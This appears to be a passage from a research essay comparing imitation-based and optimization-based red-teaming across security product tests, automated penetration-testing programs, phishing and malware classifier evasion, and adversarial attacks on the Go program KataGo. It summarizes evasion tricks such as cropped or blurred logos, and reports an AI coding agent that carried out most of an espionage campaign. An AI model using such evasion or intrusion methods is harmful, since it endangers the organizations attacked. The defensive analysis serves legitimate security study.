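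These replies address the burden of the test more than the fact that vendors know the script. A forum may even give vendors more warning of what the test will contain. But Clancy regards preparation as one of the benefits, since a vendor that improves its product for the test also improves it for its customers. That is true if the product gets better at recognizing what Scattered Spider does, but not if the vendor just uses a setting that nobody would use at work. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these cases, which is presumably why MITRE began in 2024 to record the number of alerts.

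*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by September 2026 CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined PIVOT, a new testing program run by the British firm SE Labs. CrowdStrike and Sophos had celebrated perfect scores the year before.

### Threat-led tests of financial firms

European financial regulators use emulation differently. In 2018, the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, their framework for testing banks and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that took effect in January 2025, made similar tests compulsory for firms that the authorities select, normally at least once every three years. Testers attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders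 can't prepare for the planned attack.

The law calls this threat-led penetration testing and requires it to mimic the tactics, techniques and procedures of real attackers who pose a genuine threat. Threat intelligence specialists first study the firm, its weak points and the groups likely to attack it, and propose scenarios. Under detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025, the firm's control team selects at least three of these scenarios. At most one may use a forward-looking, even fictional, threat instead of current intelligence. The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access so that they can test the systems beyond the defence that stopped them.

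With three scenarios, up to a third of the test can cover an attack that nobody has recorded. This is more than MITRE's evaluations allow, but the firm may instead base all three scenarios on intelligence and invent none. Testers under TIBER-EU also have some freedom within a scenario, since they are meant to combine the techniques of several relevant groups and not merely repeat past attacks. In the invented example of the four strategies, a tester following these rules could try Strategy D, but only if an expert had thought of it, and the rules do not require anyone to search for it.

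The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two tests by the US government's cybersecurity agency. The agency's red teams reached domain-level control at both organizations, which amounts to control of the system that manages a network's accounts and machines. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organizations are a tiny sample, but product evaluations leave out much of what went wrong or right in these tests, including how a company sets up its alarms and whether anyone acts on them.

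### Programs that search for a way in

Penetration testing, in its general sense, looks for weaknesses in a system without necessarily imitating a particular attacker. People have traditionally done this work, and researchers have tried to automate it with reinforcement learning, a form of optimization in which a program learns by trial and error. These researchers often use capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player must exploit a weakness to reach a hidden "flag".

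Zennaro and Erdődi (2020), in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, built simulated puzzles for a simple method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (highest Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

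Here r is the immediate reward, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The program typically lost 1 point for each attempt and gained 100 for the flag, so it learned to take short routes.

In the easiest puzzle, a server had 64 numbered entry points, one of them vulnerable. The best strategy is to scan the server to find the weak entry point, then attack it. The program started with no information about scanning and needed almost 200 complete games to learn this strategy, far more than a person would. Zennaro and Erdődi then let the server respond by moving the vulnerable service to another of 16 entry points whenever it detected a scan. If it detected every scan, the service had always moved by the time the program attacked, so the program could only guess and gained little from adapting to its target.

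The comparison with imitation used a harder puzzle, a server with several services and different kinds of weakness. By a rough count, it had more than two million possible situations. One program learned only by trial and error, for 100,000 episodes. Three others began with 100, 200 or 500 demonstrations of successful attacks and then practised for 100 more episodes. The program without demonstrations needed almost 2,000 episodes to reach the average reward of the one with 100 demonstrations, and all 100,000 to match the one with 500.

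Demonstrations therefore save a lot of practice, but the imitators practised too, so the experiment did not compare pure imitation with pure optimization. The demonstrations represented what a hypothetical human expert would do and did not come from records of criminals. They also included only successes, whereas records of real attacks would include many failures. The experiment measured how quickly a program captured a flag that the designers had hidden, and did not count routes that the demonstrators had missed. Zennaro and Erdődi warn that demonstrations make a program less likely to discover strategies unlike those of people.

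Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *GAIL-PT*, extended the idea with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. One chooses attacks, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish those choices from an expert's. The first network is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its choices as the expert's, so it gradually comes to behave like the expert. The expert examples were successful actions saved from models already trained by reinforcement learning, because Chen and colleagues found no public records of experts' attacks and considered it expensive to collect them. Their small simulated network had only one best route, and they enlarged the set of examples by repeating it. GAIL-PT therefore learned from attacks found by optimization, which could hardly show what real intruders prefer.

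GAIL-PT was compared mainly with DeepExploit, an automated tool that also uses reinforcement learning. The target was Metasploitable2, a practice machine deliberately built with security flaws. Over 200,000 training episodes, one version of GAIL-PT gained full control of the machine 75.7% more often than DeepExploit, and another did so 46.5% more often in about half the first version's time. The second version also needed 55.7% less time than DeepExploit to exploit flaws in 11 kinds of service. Part of this saving came from a different learning algorithm, which cut the time by 17.1% even without the expert examples. The rest of the saving suggests that good examples speed up the search for flaws already known to be there.

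*Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) combines the two approaches more directly. Its planner has more than 1,700 attack actions, most of them from Caldera's library and 22 derived from MITRE's emulation of APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can run, and yields information if it works. The planner links two actions when the results of one satisfy conditions of the other, and values each action by its own reward plus a discounted share of the rewards it leads to.

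Suppose the planner's goal is to send out sensitive files, which it must first find and then compress. Sending them earns 1,000 points and every other action earns 1. The planner multiplies a reward by 0.4 for each step it lies in the future, so compressing the files is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and finding them is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 1,000, or about 161. The planner always picks the most valuable action whose conditions are met. At the start it can only look for the files, and if one way of finding them fails, it tries another.

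The available actions thus come from records, and optimization chooses among them. The planner can combine recorded actions in an order that no group has used, but it cannot select an action missing from the library, as with Strategy D in the formula for combining the two methods. Users can restrict the planner to one group's techniques or make it favour actions that are harder to detect.

In the main test, *Bounty Hunter* took control of a virtual network of two workstations and a server in about 12.5 minutes, given only a range of addresses to scan. When one way of finding a password failed, it found another. When the researchers had it choose actions at random, in proportion to their value, 1,000 runs produced 999 different sequences. This did little to remedy mode collapse, because the sequences mixed the same four main actions, one of which had an alternative version, with actions irrelevant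 to the goal. When the researchers raised the value of the goal tenfold, the planner strayed less from it and produced 628 different sequences. A tester who counts sequences will therefore report hundreds of attacks, even though a defender would see only a few ways in.

| System | Source of its attacks | Compared with | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennaro and Erdődi's programs | Trial and error, with or without demonstrations | One another | Simulated puzzles |
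| GAIL-PT | Successful runs of trained models | DeepExploit and Q-learning | A practice machine and simulated networks |
| *Bounty Hunter* | Caldera's library and MITRE's APT29 emulation | Other tools, by a checklist of features | A small virtual network with weakened defences |

None of the three teams reported a test on a working company's network, and none compared its program with a human red team on the same target. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues disabled the antivirus software, which a real intruder would have had to get past, because common products block Caldera's standard tools. They argue that users can supply tools that escape detection, and that users of emulation software seldom prioritize this kind of realism.

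Search programs have since become much stronger. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had built and hardened. The models worked without human help, and the designers had planted no route for an attacker to find. The test therefore avoided the main weakness of the earlier experiments, which always included a deliberate flaw. The network was still a simulation, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments. Such models also make the two methods harder to separate, since their training data includes a great deal about past attacks.

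### Known techniques and new flaws

The case for emulation depends on intruders repeating what earlier intruders did. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 of their observations of what these users did fitted existing entries in the ATT&CK catalogue.

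This is less reassuring than it looks, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail for the matching, and ATT&CK's entries are broad. An attack through a previously unknown flaw would still fit the entry for exploiting internet-facing software. The data also cover only the parts of attacks that people asked Claude to help with. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, though intruders may well move between machines without help. A red-team policy fitted to these records would therefore spend too much time on preparation.

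A single emulation tests only a small share of even the known techniques. The 2024 MITRE round included 14 techniques from North Korean hackers, 16 from the ransomware group CL0P and 31 from another ransomware group, LockBit, for a total of at most 61. Guru and colleagues counted 482 in their accounts, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because theirs includes subdivisions of techniques. Coverage also depends on how often attackers use each technique. Each of the four most common appears in more than half of the accounts, so a short list that included those four would cover more of what attackers do than 61 out of 482 suggests.

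ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack by itself. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which Claude Code, its programming agent, had done most of the work. The attackers compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) notes that they used 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of many medium-risk users. The agent chained these techniques together and decided what to do next, with human input at only a few key moments. A tester could replay all 30 from a script without learning whether the defenders could keep up with an attacker that changes its plan at machine speed. A program that searches for attacks resembles this threat more closely than a replay does, even though it uses the same techniques.

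Figures on how intruders first get in give a rough idea of the part new flaws could play. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in its 2025 data began with the exploitation of a software flaw. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials, which accounted for 13% according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The security company Rapid7 (2026) found the opposite order, with 43.9% of incidents in its 2025 data beginning with valid accounts that lacked a second login check and 24.6% with exploited flaws. The difference probably reflects whose incidents each company sees and how it classifies them.

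Neither figure separates flaws that only the attacker knew about from flaws that the victim could have patched, so at most about a quarter or a third of these intrusions began with a new flaw. The true share is likely to be much lower, because old flaws remain open for a long time. eSecurity Planet reports that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws.

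The mix of entry methods can still change quickly. According to TechTarget, 20% of attacks began with exploited flaws in 2024, and 31% did in 2025. A tester who chose entry methods in proportion to the 2024 records would have given flaws too little weight in 2025, even though the catalogue listed the methods used in both years.

Searching matters most for finding the flaws themselves. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Emulating a past group could not have exposed these flaws before someone discovered them, because there was no attack to copy. It could have tested whether a company would notice an intruder who used them to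 get in, since the intruder's next steps might well have been familiar.

The flaws soon appeared in the records. By October 26, attackers had used them to break into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, though there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Rapid7 found that, across many flaws, the median time from publication to appearance on the US government's list fell from 8.5 days to 5. An emulation plan updated once a year will miss many of the entry methods that attackers have begun to use.

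## Phishing pages and malware

Intruders often begin by stealing a password through a phishing page, which imitates a real login page, or by infecting a computer with malware (harmful software). Security companies block both partly with classifiers, programs that learn from examples to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. A gradient attack uses a classifier's internal parameters to calculate which small changes to an input would most reduce the input's harmfulness score. The attacker makes those changes, recalculates and repeats until the classifier accepts the input.

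Researchers have written thousands of papers on fooling classifiers, many of them about gradient attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals mostly use much simpler methods. Its evidence comes from a phishing detector, Facebook's defences against spam and a hacking contest.

### A month of phishing pages

The detector was a commercial product that compares the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands' sites. It scores each page, blocks those with high scores and sends those with uncertain scores to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave 9,174 of them uncertain scores. Two of the researchers searched these by eye for pages that someone might have altered to fool the detector. They stopped when they had 100, after viewing about 4,600. The rest had received uncertain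 scores for more ordinary reasons, such as a brand's new logo.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading a company's name in an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. None of them requires knowing the classifier's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

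A phisher can succeed with a page that gets an uncertain score, even though the detector has not missed it completely. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector with a similar queue for analysts. Pages in that queue scored below the threshold for automatic blocking, so users could open them.

### Facebook's filters and two contests

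Facebook's defences against spam have four layers. The first looks for scripts and other automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity, such as posting to many people very quickly. Only the fourth examines the content, with the kind of classifier that most research papers attack. Fooling that classifier doesn't help a spammer whom an earlier layer has blocked, and the spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The first layer also stops the rapid, repeated queries that many published attacks need. This case study explains why gradient attacks would be difficult on Facebook, but it has no data on how often anyone tries them.

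In the 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages, which had to look the same as before but score below 0.1 on each of seven detectors. If teams tied, the one with the fewest queries to the detectors won. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The entrant with 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, made their last submission on day 42, the final day. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack requires because it leaves out people's time and expertise.

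The contest is weaker evidence against automated search. The fourth team probably automated its attack and got the same perfect result, and Apruzzese and colleagues think this took little human effort. The winners said they first considered building a copy of the detectors to attack, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. A criminal who can query a detector freely doesn't have that reason to avoid building a copy.

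An appendix describes a 2020 contest in which attackers had to get 50 malware samples past a set of detectors. The best detector stopped 77% of the samples they submitted, but the winners got all 50 past every detector by hiding them inside other programs, a simple and well-known technique.

### Where to spend a tester's time

If Apruzzese and colleagues are right, a test built only from optimized attacks consists mostly of attacks that few people make. Its coverage may be close to zero, and a filter could pass it and still let through a page with a cropped logo. They found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% included experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a system in real use. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, asked why his company should prioritize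 such attacks when more common ones already got past detection.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this question into a calculation. Suppose an ordinary classifier has accuracy A, and a share p of its inputs are attacks designed to fool it, all of which succeed. A company could replace it with a robust classifier, which costs z in accuracy but makes no more mistakes on these attacks than on other inputs. If all mistakes are equally costly, the two classifiers do equally well when

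(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = p · A. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, the robust classifier must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the expense of training it. If attacks are rarer, it can give up even less accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary mistake cost the same. If the attack does ten times as much damage, the same calculation favours a robust classifier with an accuracy as low as about 86%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. They still advise most companies against robust classifiers.

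Rare attacks may also come from the most dangerous attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues think that Berlin and the researchers who disagree with him have different attackers in mind. A company like Sophos worries about large-scale attacks, whereas many papers assume a subtle attacker with a particular target. A tester who samples from a month of phishing will mostly see the large-scale kind.

### What the records leave out

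The search through the phishing pages would probably have missed the best gradient attacks, because a completely successful one would lower the page's score so far that it never reached the queue of uncertain cases. The researchers also chose pages by eye, although a gradient attack can change an image too slightly for a person to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues accept they cannot rule out gradient attacks, since only the attacker knows for certain how a page was made. They call for forensic methods that could settle the question, and end their paper by allowing that real attackers may compute gradients.

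Pages that detectors missed altogether are better evidence on this point. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examines such pages and again finds simple changes. Among logo-based detectors, added text accounted for 15.3% of the failures, alternative logos for 11.7% and missing logos for 4.8%. But some altered logos still looked much like the originals, which could mean that attackers are learning to stay just below the detection threshold.

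Another source is the people who receive the attacks. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of messages that users at five companies reported after every automatic filter had missed them. Such a collection includes attacks missing from a filter's own logs, but only those that somebody recognized. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages supplied by the detector's maker were crude, but some of the better ones fooled most participants, even IT experts. Users' reports will therefore contain too many crude attacks and too few good ones.

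### The cheapest attack that works

Even a complete record would describe only what attackers did against the filters of the time. Suppose altering a logo costs a phisher $1 per page and 20% of the altered pages get through, so each success costs $5. An automated search costs $9 per page and works 90% of the time, or $10 per success. Phishers who compare these costs will alter logos, and the records will contain no optimized attacks. If the defender then improves the filter so that only 5% of the altered pages get through, each success costs $20 and the search becomes cheaper. Phishers would also switch if better software cut the cost of a search to $4 per page, even if the filter stayed the same.

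Apruzzese and colleagues reason similarly. They see a defence as a way to raise the attacker's costs, and expect criminals to try to evade a filter only when the benefit exceeds the cost. They think it is appropriate for researchers to study attackers who know everything about a system, but reasonable for companies to deal with common threats first. Their claim is about what attackers find worthwhile now, and they allow for more powerful attackers in future. Their pages came from a single month, so they could not observe what phishers did once the company had learned to catch the simple tricks.

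In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that easy, realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by 3–10%, though some detectors were immune. An attacker who sends out thousands of pages can profit from such changes even if they seldom work.

Malware authors already adapt to the filters they face. *Trident* (2026) describes earlier research which found that they often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise the code until nothing detects it. This is optimization without gradients, since they are searching for code that evades particular detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an automated version, in which the attacker tries random changes and keeps the best one. So even if the records contain no gradient attacks, it does not follow that a tester can do without search.

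Recent evidence on whether real attackers use gradients has changed little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It gives two practical reasons: outsiders cannot see the classifier's parameters, and these systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. A malware author with access to a public scanner cannot see the parameters either, but can submit files and read the results, which is enough for a search that doesn't use gradients.

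AI could make that kind of search take much less effort. Most of the malicious accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to develop malware, although that count does not separate writing new malware from rewriting existing malware to avoid detection. A model that can revise code and read a scanner's results could do both steps of the search, so simple tricks would save attackers much less effort by comparison.

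### Training on attacks and testing on later malware

A more direct way to compare the two approaches is to train a detector on each kind of attack and see which detector catches more of the malware that appears afterwards. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, did this with a public collection of a million Windows files from 2018 or earlier and about 3.7 million files that the antivirus company Avast collected in the second half of 2019. They trained classifiers on three months of the public data and tested them on the following month, or trained on four weeks of Avast's data and tested on the following week, then moved both periods forward and repeated this. The main comparison used the 21 malware families in each collection that changed most over time.

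One set of classifiers trained on extra samples from a gradient attack. Another trained on samples from a pair of neural networks. These networks had learned how each malware family's files changed from one period to the next, and they applied similar changes to recent malware. This second method imitates both attackers' malware and the way they change it. For comparison, a third set trained on some real malware from the test period, which no defender could have in advance. The table shows the average change in the share of malware detected, in percentage points, compared with ordinary retraining on recent files.

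| Extra training samples | Public data | Avast data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Predictions from past changes | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |

Imitation achieved 22% of the possible gain on the public data and 46% on Avast's, while the gradient attacks achieved almost none. In one week, imitation raised detection by 13 points. But in the last week of the Avast data, it also produced three times as many false alarms as ordinary retraining. In an earlier comparison covering all malware families in the Avast data, training on gradient attacks made classifiers better at detecting gradient attacks, but real malware authors had evidently made other changes.

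Two older studies of spam filters had more success with optimization. Bošanský and colleagues report that in one study, a filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, while a filter trained against a calculated worst-case opponent stayed above 95%. In the other, the scores of standard filters fell by up to 17%, while the scores of filters trained to anticipate attackers fell by up to 7%. Bošanský and colleagues set a harder test because they compared against regularly retrained classifiers, and retraining already keeps up with much of the change. Spam may also be easier to anticipate, since a spammer can get past a filter by swapping or misspelling words.

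The gradient attacks on malware were also handicapped because they changed the numbers that represent a file in the classifier, not the file itself, so some of the results may not have corresponded to any program that could run. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares training on attacks of this sort with training on altered malware files. It finds that 6,000 unrealistic examples gave less protection against realistic attacks than 1,500 realistic ones, although the same tool produced both the realistic training examples and the test attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) likewise reports that Android malware detectors trained on changes to the numbers remained vulnerable to changes in real apps. The poor result for optimization in the Avast study may therefore owe as much to the unrealistic changes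 as to the search. A search limited to changes that leave the malware working might have predicted later samples better, but Bošanský and colleagues did not test one.

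## The attack on Go programs

A search for attacks on a malware detector can produce files that don't run. The board game Go avoids this problem because an attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and the rules settle who has won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether optimization could find a serious weakness in a Go program that no human could normally beat.

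In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

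### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, an attacker that wins by getting one particular opponent to play badly. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the network's parameters. KataGo did not learn from the games.

The attacker's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. It learned only from its own moves, because also learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. Before each move it searched ahead with 600 visits. A Go program's search normally assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the program does. Wang and colleagues changed the search to draw a move from KataGo's network whenever it reached KataGo's turn. This predicted KataGo's play well when KataGo didn't search, but underestimated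 its strength when it did. A more accurate version ran KataGo's own search at each of those turns, but this took too much computation for most of the experiments.

An untrained attacker would lose nearly every game against the full program and learn little. It therefore began against an early version of KataGo with no search and moved on to a later version each time it won more than half of its games. After 11 versions, Wang and colleagues let the latest one search with 2 visits per move, then repeatedly doubled that number up to 131,072. The attacker had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

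Training the attack took 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a single V100 chip running for a day. Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used at most 14% as much computation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later reported a higher figure for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, which lowers the share to about 10%.

This was the second attack. The first took only 20 GPU-days and exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while its network predicted an easy win. The attacker then passed too and won on points in 99.9% of games. Human players would have agreed to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, but KataGo lost under the computer rules it had trained with. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing no longer affected the result, and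 the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They found the more serious weakness only when they repeated the training against the patched program.

### A ring of stones

The second attacker places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker gradually encloses from outside and captures. For most of the game KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. A human player could save the ring with a simple move. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, which then counts the same empty points several times and rates the stones as safe.

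The table gives the attack success rate per attempt, with each game counting as one attempt.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

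More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The ring attacker plays badly against people. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, lists his wins over the earlier passing attacker by more than 250 points. The ring attacker also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was somewhat handicapped there because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of them would have helped much. Its general playing strength would have made it look like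 one of the least dangerous opponents KataGo could meet.

### What the game records contained

Many people had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before. Rings occur very rarely in ordinary games. Someone searching a large archive might have found one that a program misjudged, but nobody could have learned from the archive that a player can create a ring in almost every game, because nobody had tried. A red-team policy fitted to good players' games would also rarely choose the attacker's early moves, which are bad by normal standards.

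In one training run, Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo's own network instead of from random settings or an earlier attacker. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had improved noticeably. This fits the idea that a search starting from good play has difficulty reaching an attack made of bad moves. But it is only indirect evidence about imitation, because the run might have succeeded eventually and KataGo learned from games against itself, not from human games.

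Game records did reveal other weaknesses. Go programs often misread ladders, long chains of forced moves that beginners learn early, and they mishandled a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu fixed the ladder problem by giving KataGo's network the output of a separate ladder calculation, and the opening problem by adding Flying Dagger positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues later trained a new Go program without those positions. When the professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, he gained a large early advantage and won. The program won a second game, in which Li had agreed to avoid the opening. An attacker modelled on expert players would have found this weakness without any search.

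### People learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned to make rings himself by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same public server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls him a strong amateur, and Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

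The trained attacker was much less effective against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves. Even these rates are notable, since the best human players almost never beat these programs by normal play. Other people have since used rings to defeat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is Tencent's closed program, so an attack developed on a freely available program can work against one that outsiders cannot inspect.

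An attack first found by search thus entered the records of human play. Online players then found new arrangements of the ring, and Wu added some of them to KataGo's training. A red-team policy trained to imitate games from 2021 would have missed the attack, but one trained on games played after its discovery could include it. The search took thousands of GPU-days, but anyone who reads the published games can reuse the result without repeating the search.

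People learned the attack from the researchers who found it, so optimization can't fairly be credited with predicting what they would do. Without the publication, the attack might have stayed out of the records for years. In 2021, the records gave KataGo's users a fair picture of the games they would play.

### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

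Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. KataGo's network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it loses track of a large ring.

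| Program | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, "gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same gift attacker, replayed | 0% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same ring attacker, replayed | – | 3% | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New, ring attack | – | 75% | 56% |
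| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained further in a final round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from an early version of the original | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer program | Original attacker, trained further | – | – | 78% |

The figures are the attacker's win rates, and a dash marks a setting the comparison leaves out. The two replayed attackers form a static attack set. Someone who tested the May 2024 program only with them would have concluded that training on known attacks had solved the problem. Nasr and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with language models. The new attacker needed 293 GPU-days of extra training to win three-quarters of its games at 4,096 visits, while KataGo's training had by then taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

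The nine rounds gave some protection. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that each version of KataGo withstood the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Two attackers that had not taken part in the rounds won easily at 512 visits but won only 4–5% of games at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues do not conclude that the program is safe at 4,096 visits, because progress in training attackers is hard to predict. The original attacker had also improved little for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly got better.

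Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defender took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Finding a new weakness took much more compute than repairing a known one, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one candidate, MADRID, which searches for many different situations in which a program plays badly, without training an attacker.

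Changing the network did not remove the weakness either. The transformer program lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines both kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust than a conventional network of similar size but still vulnerable to ring positions. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program in self-play faces only an opponent with the same blind spots.

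### How many attacks?

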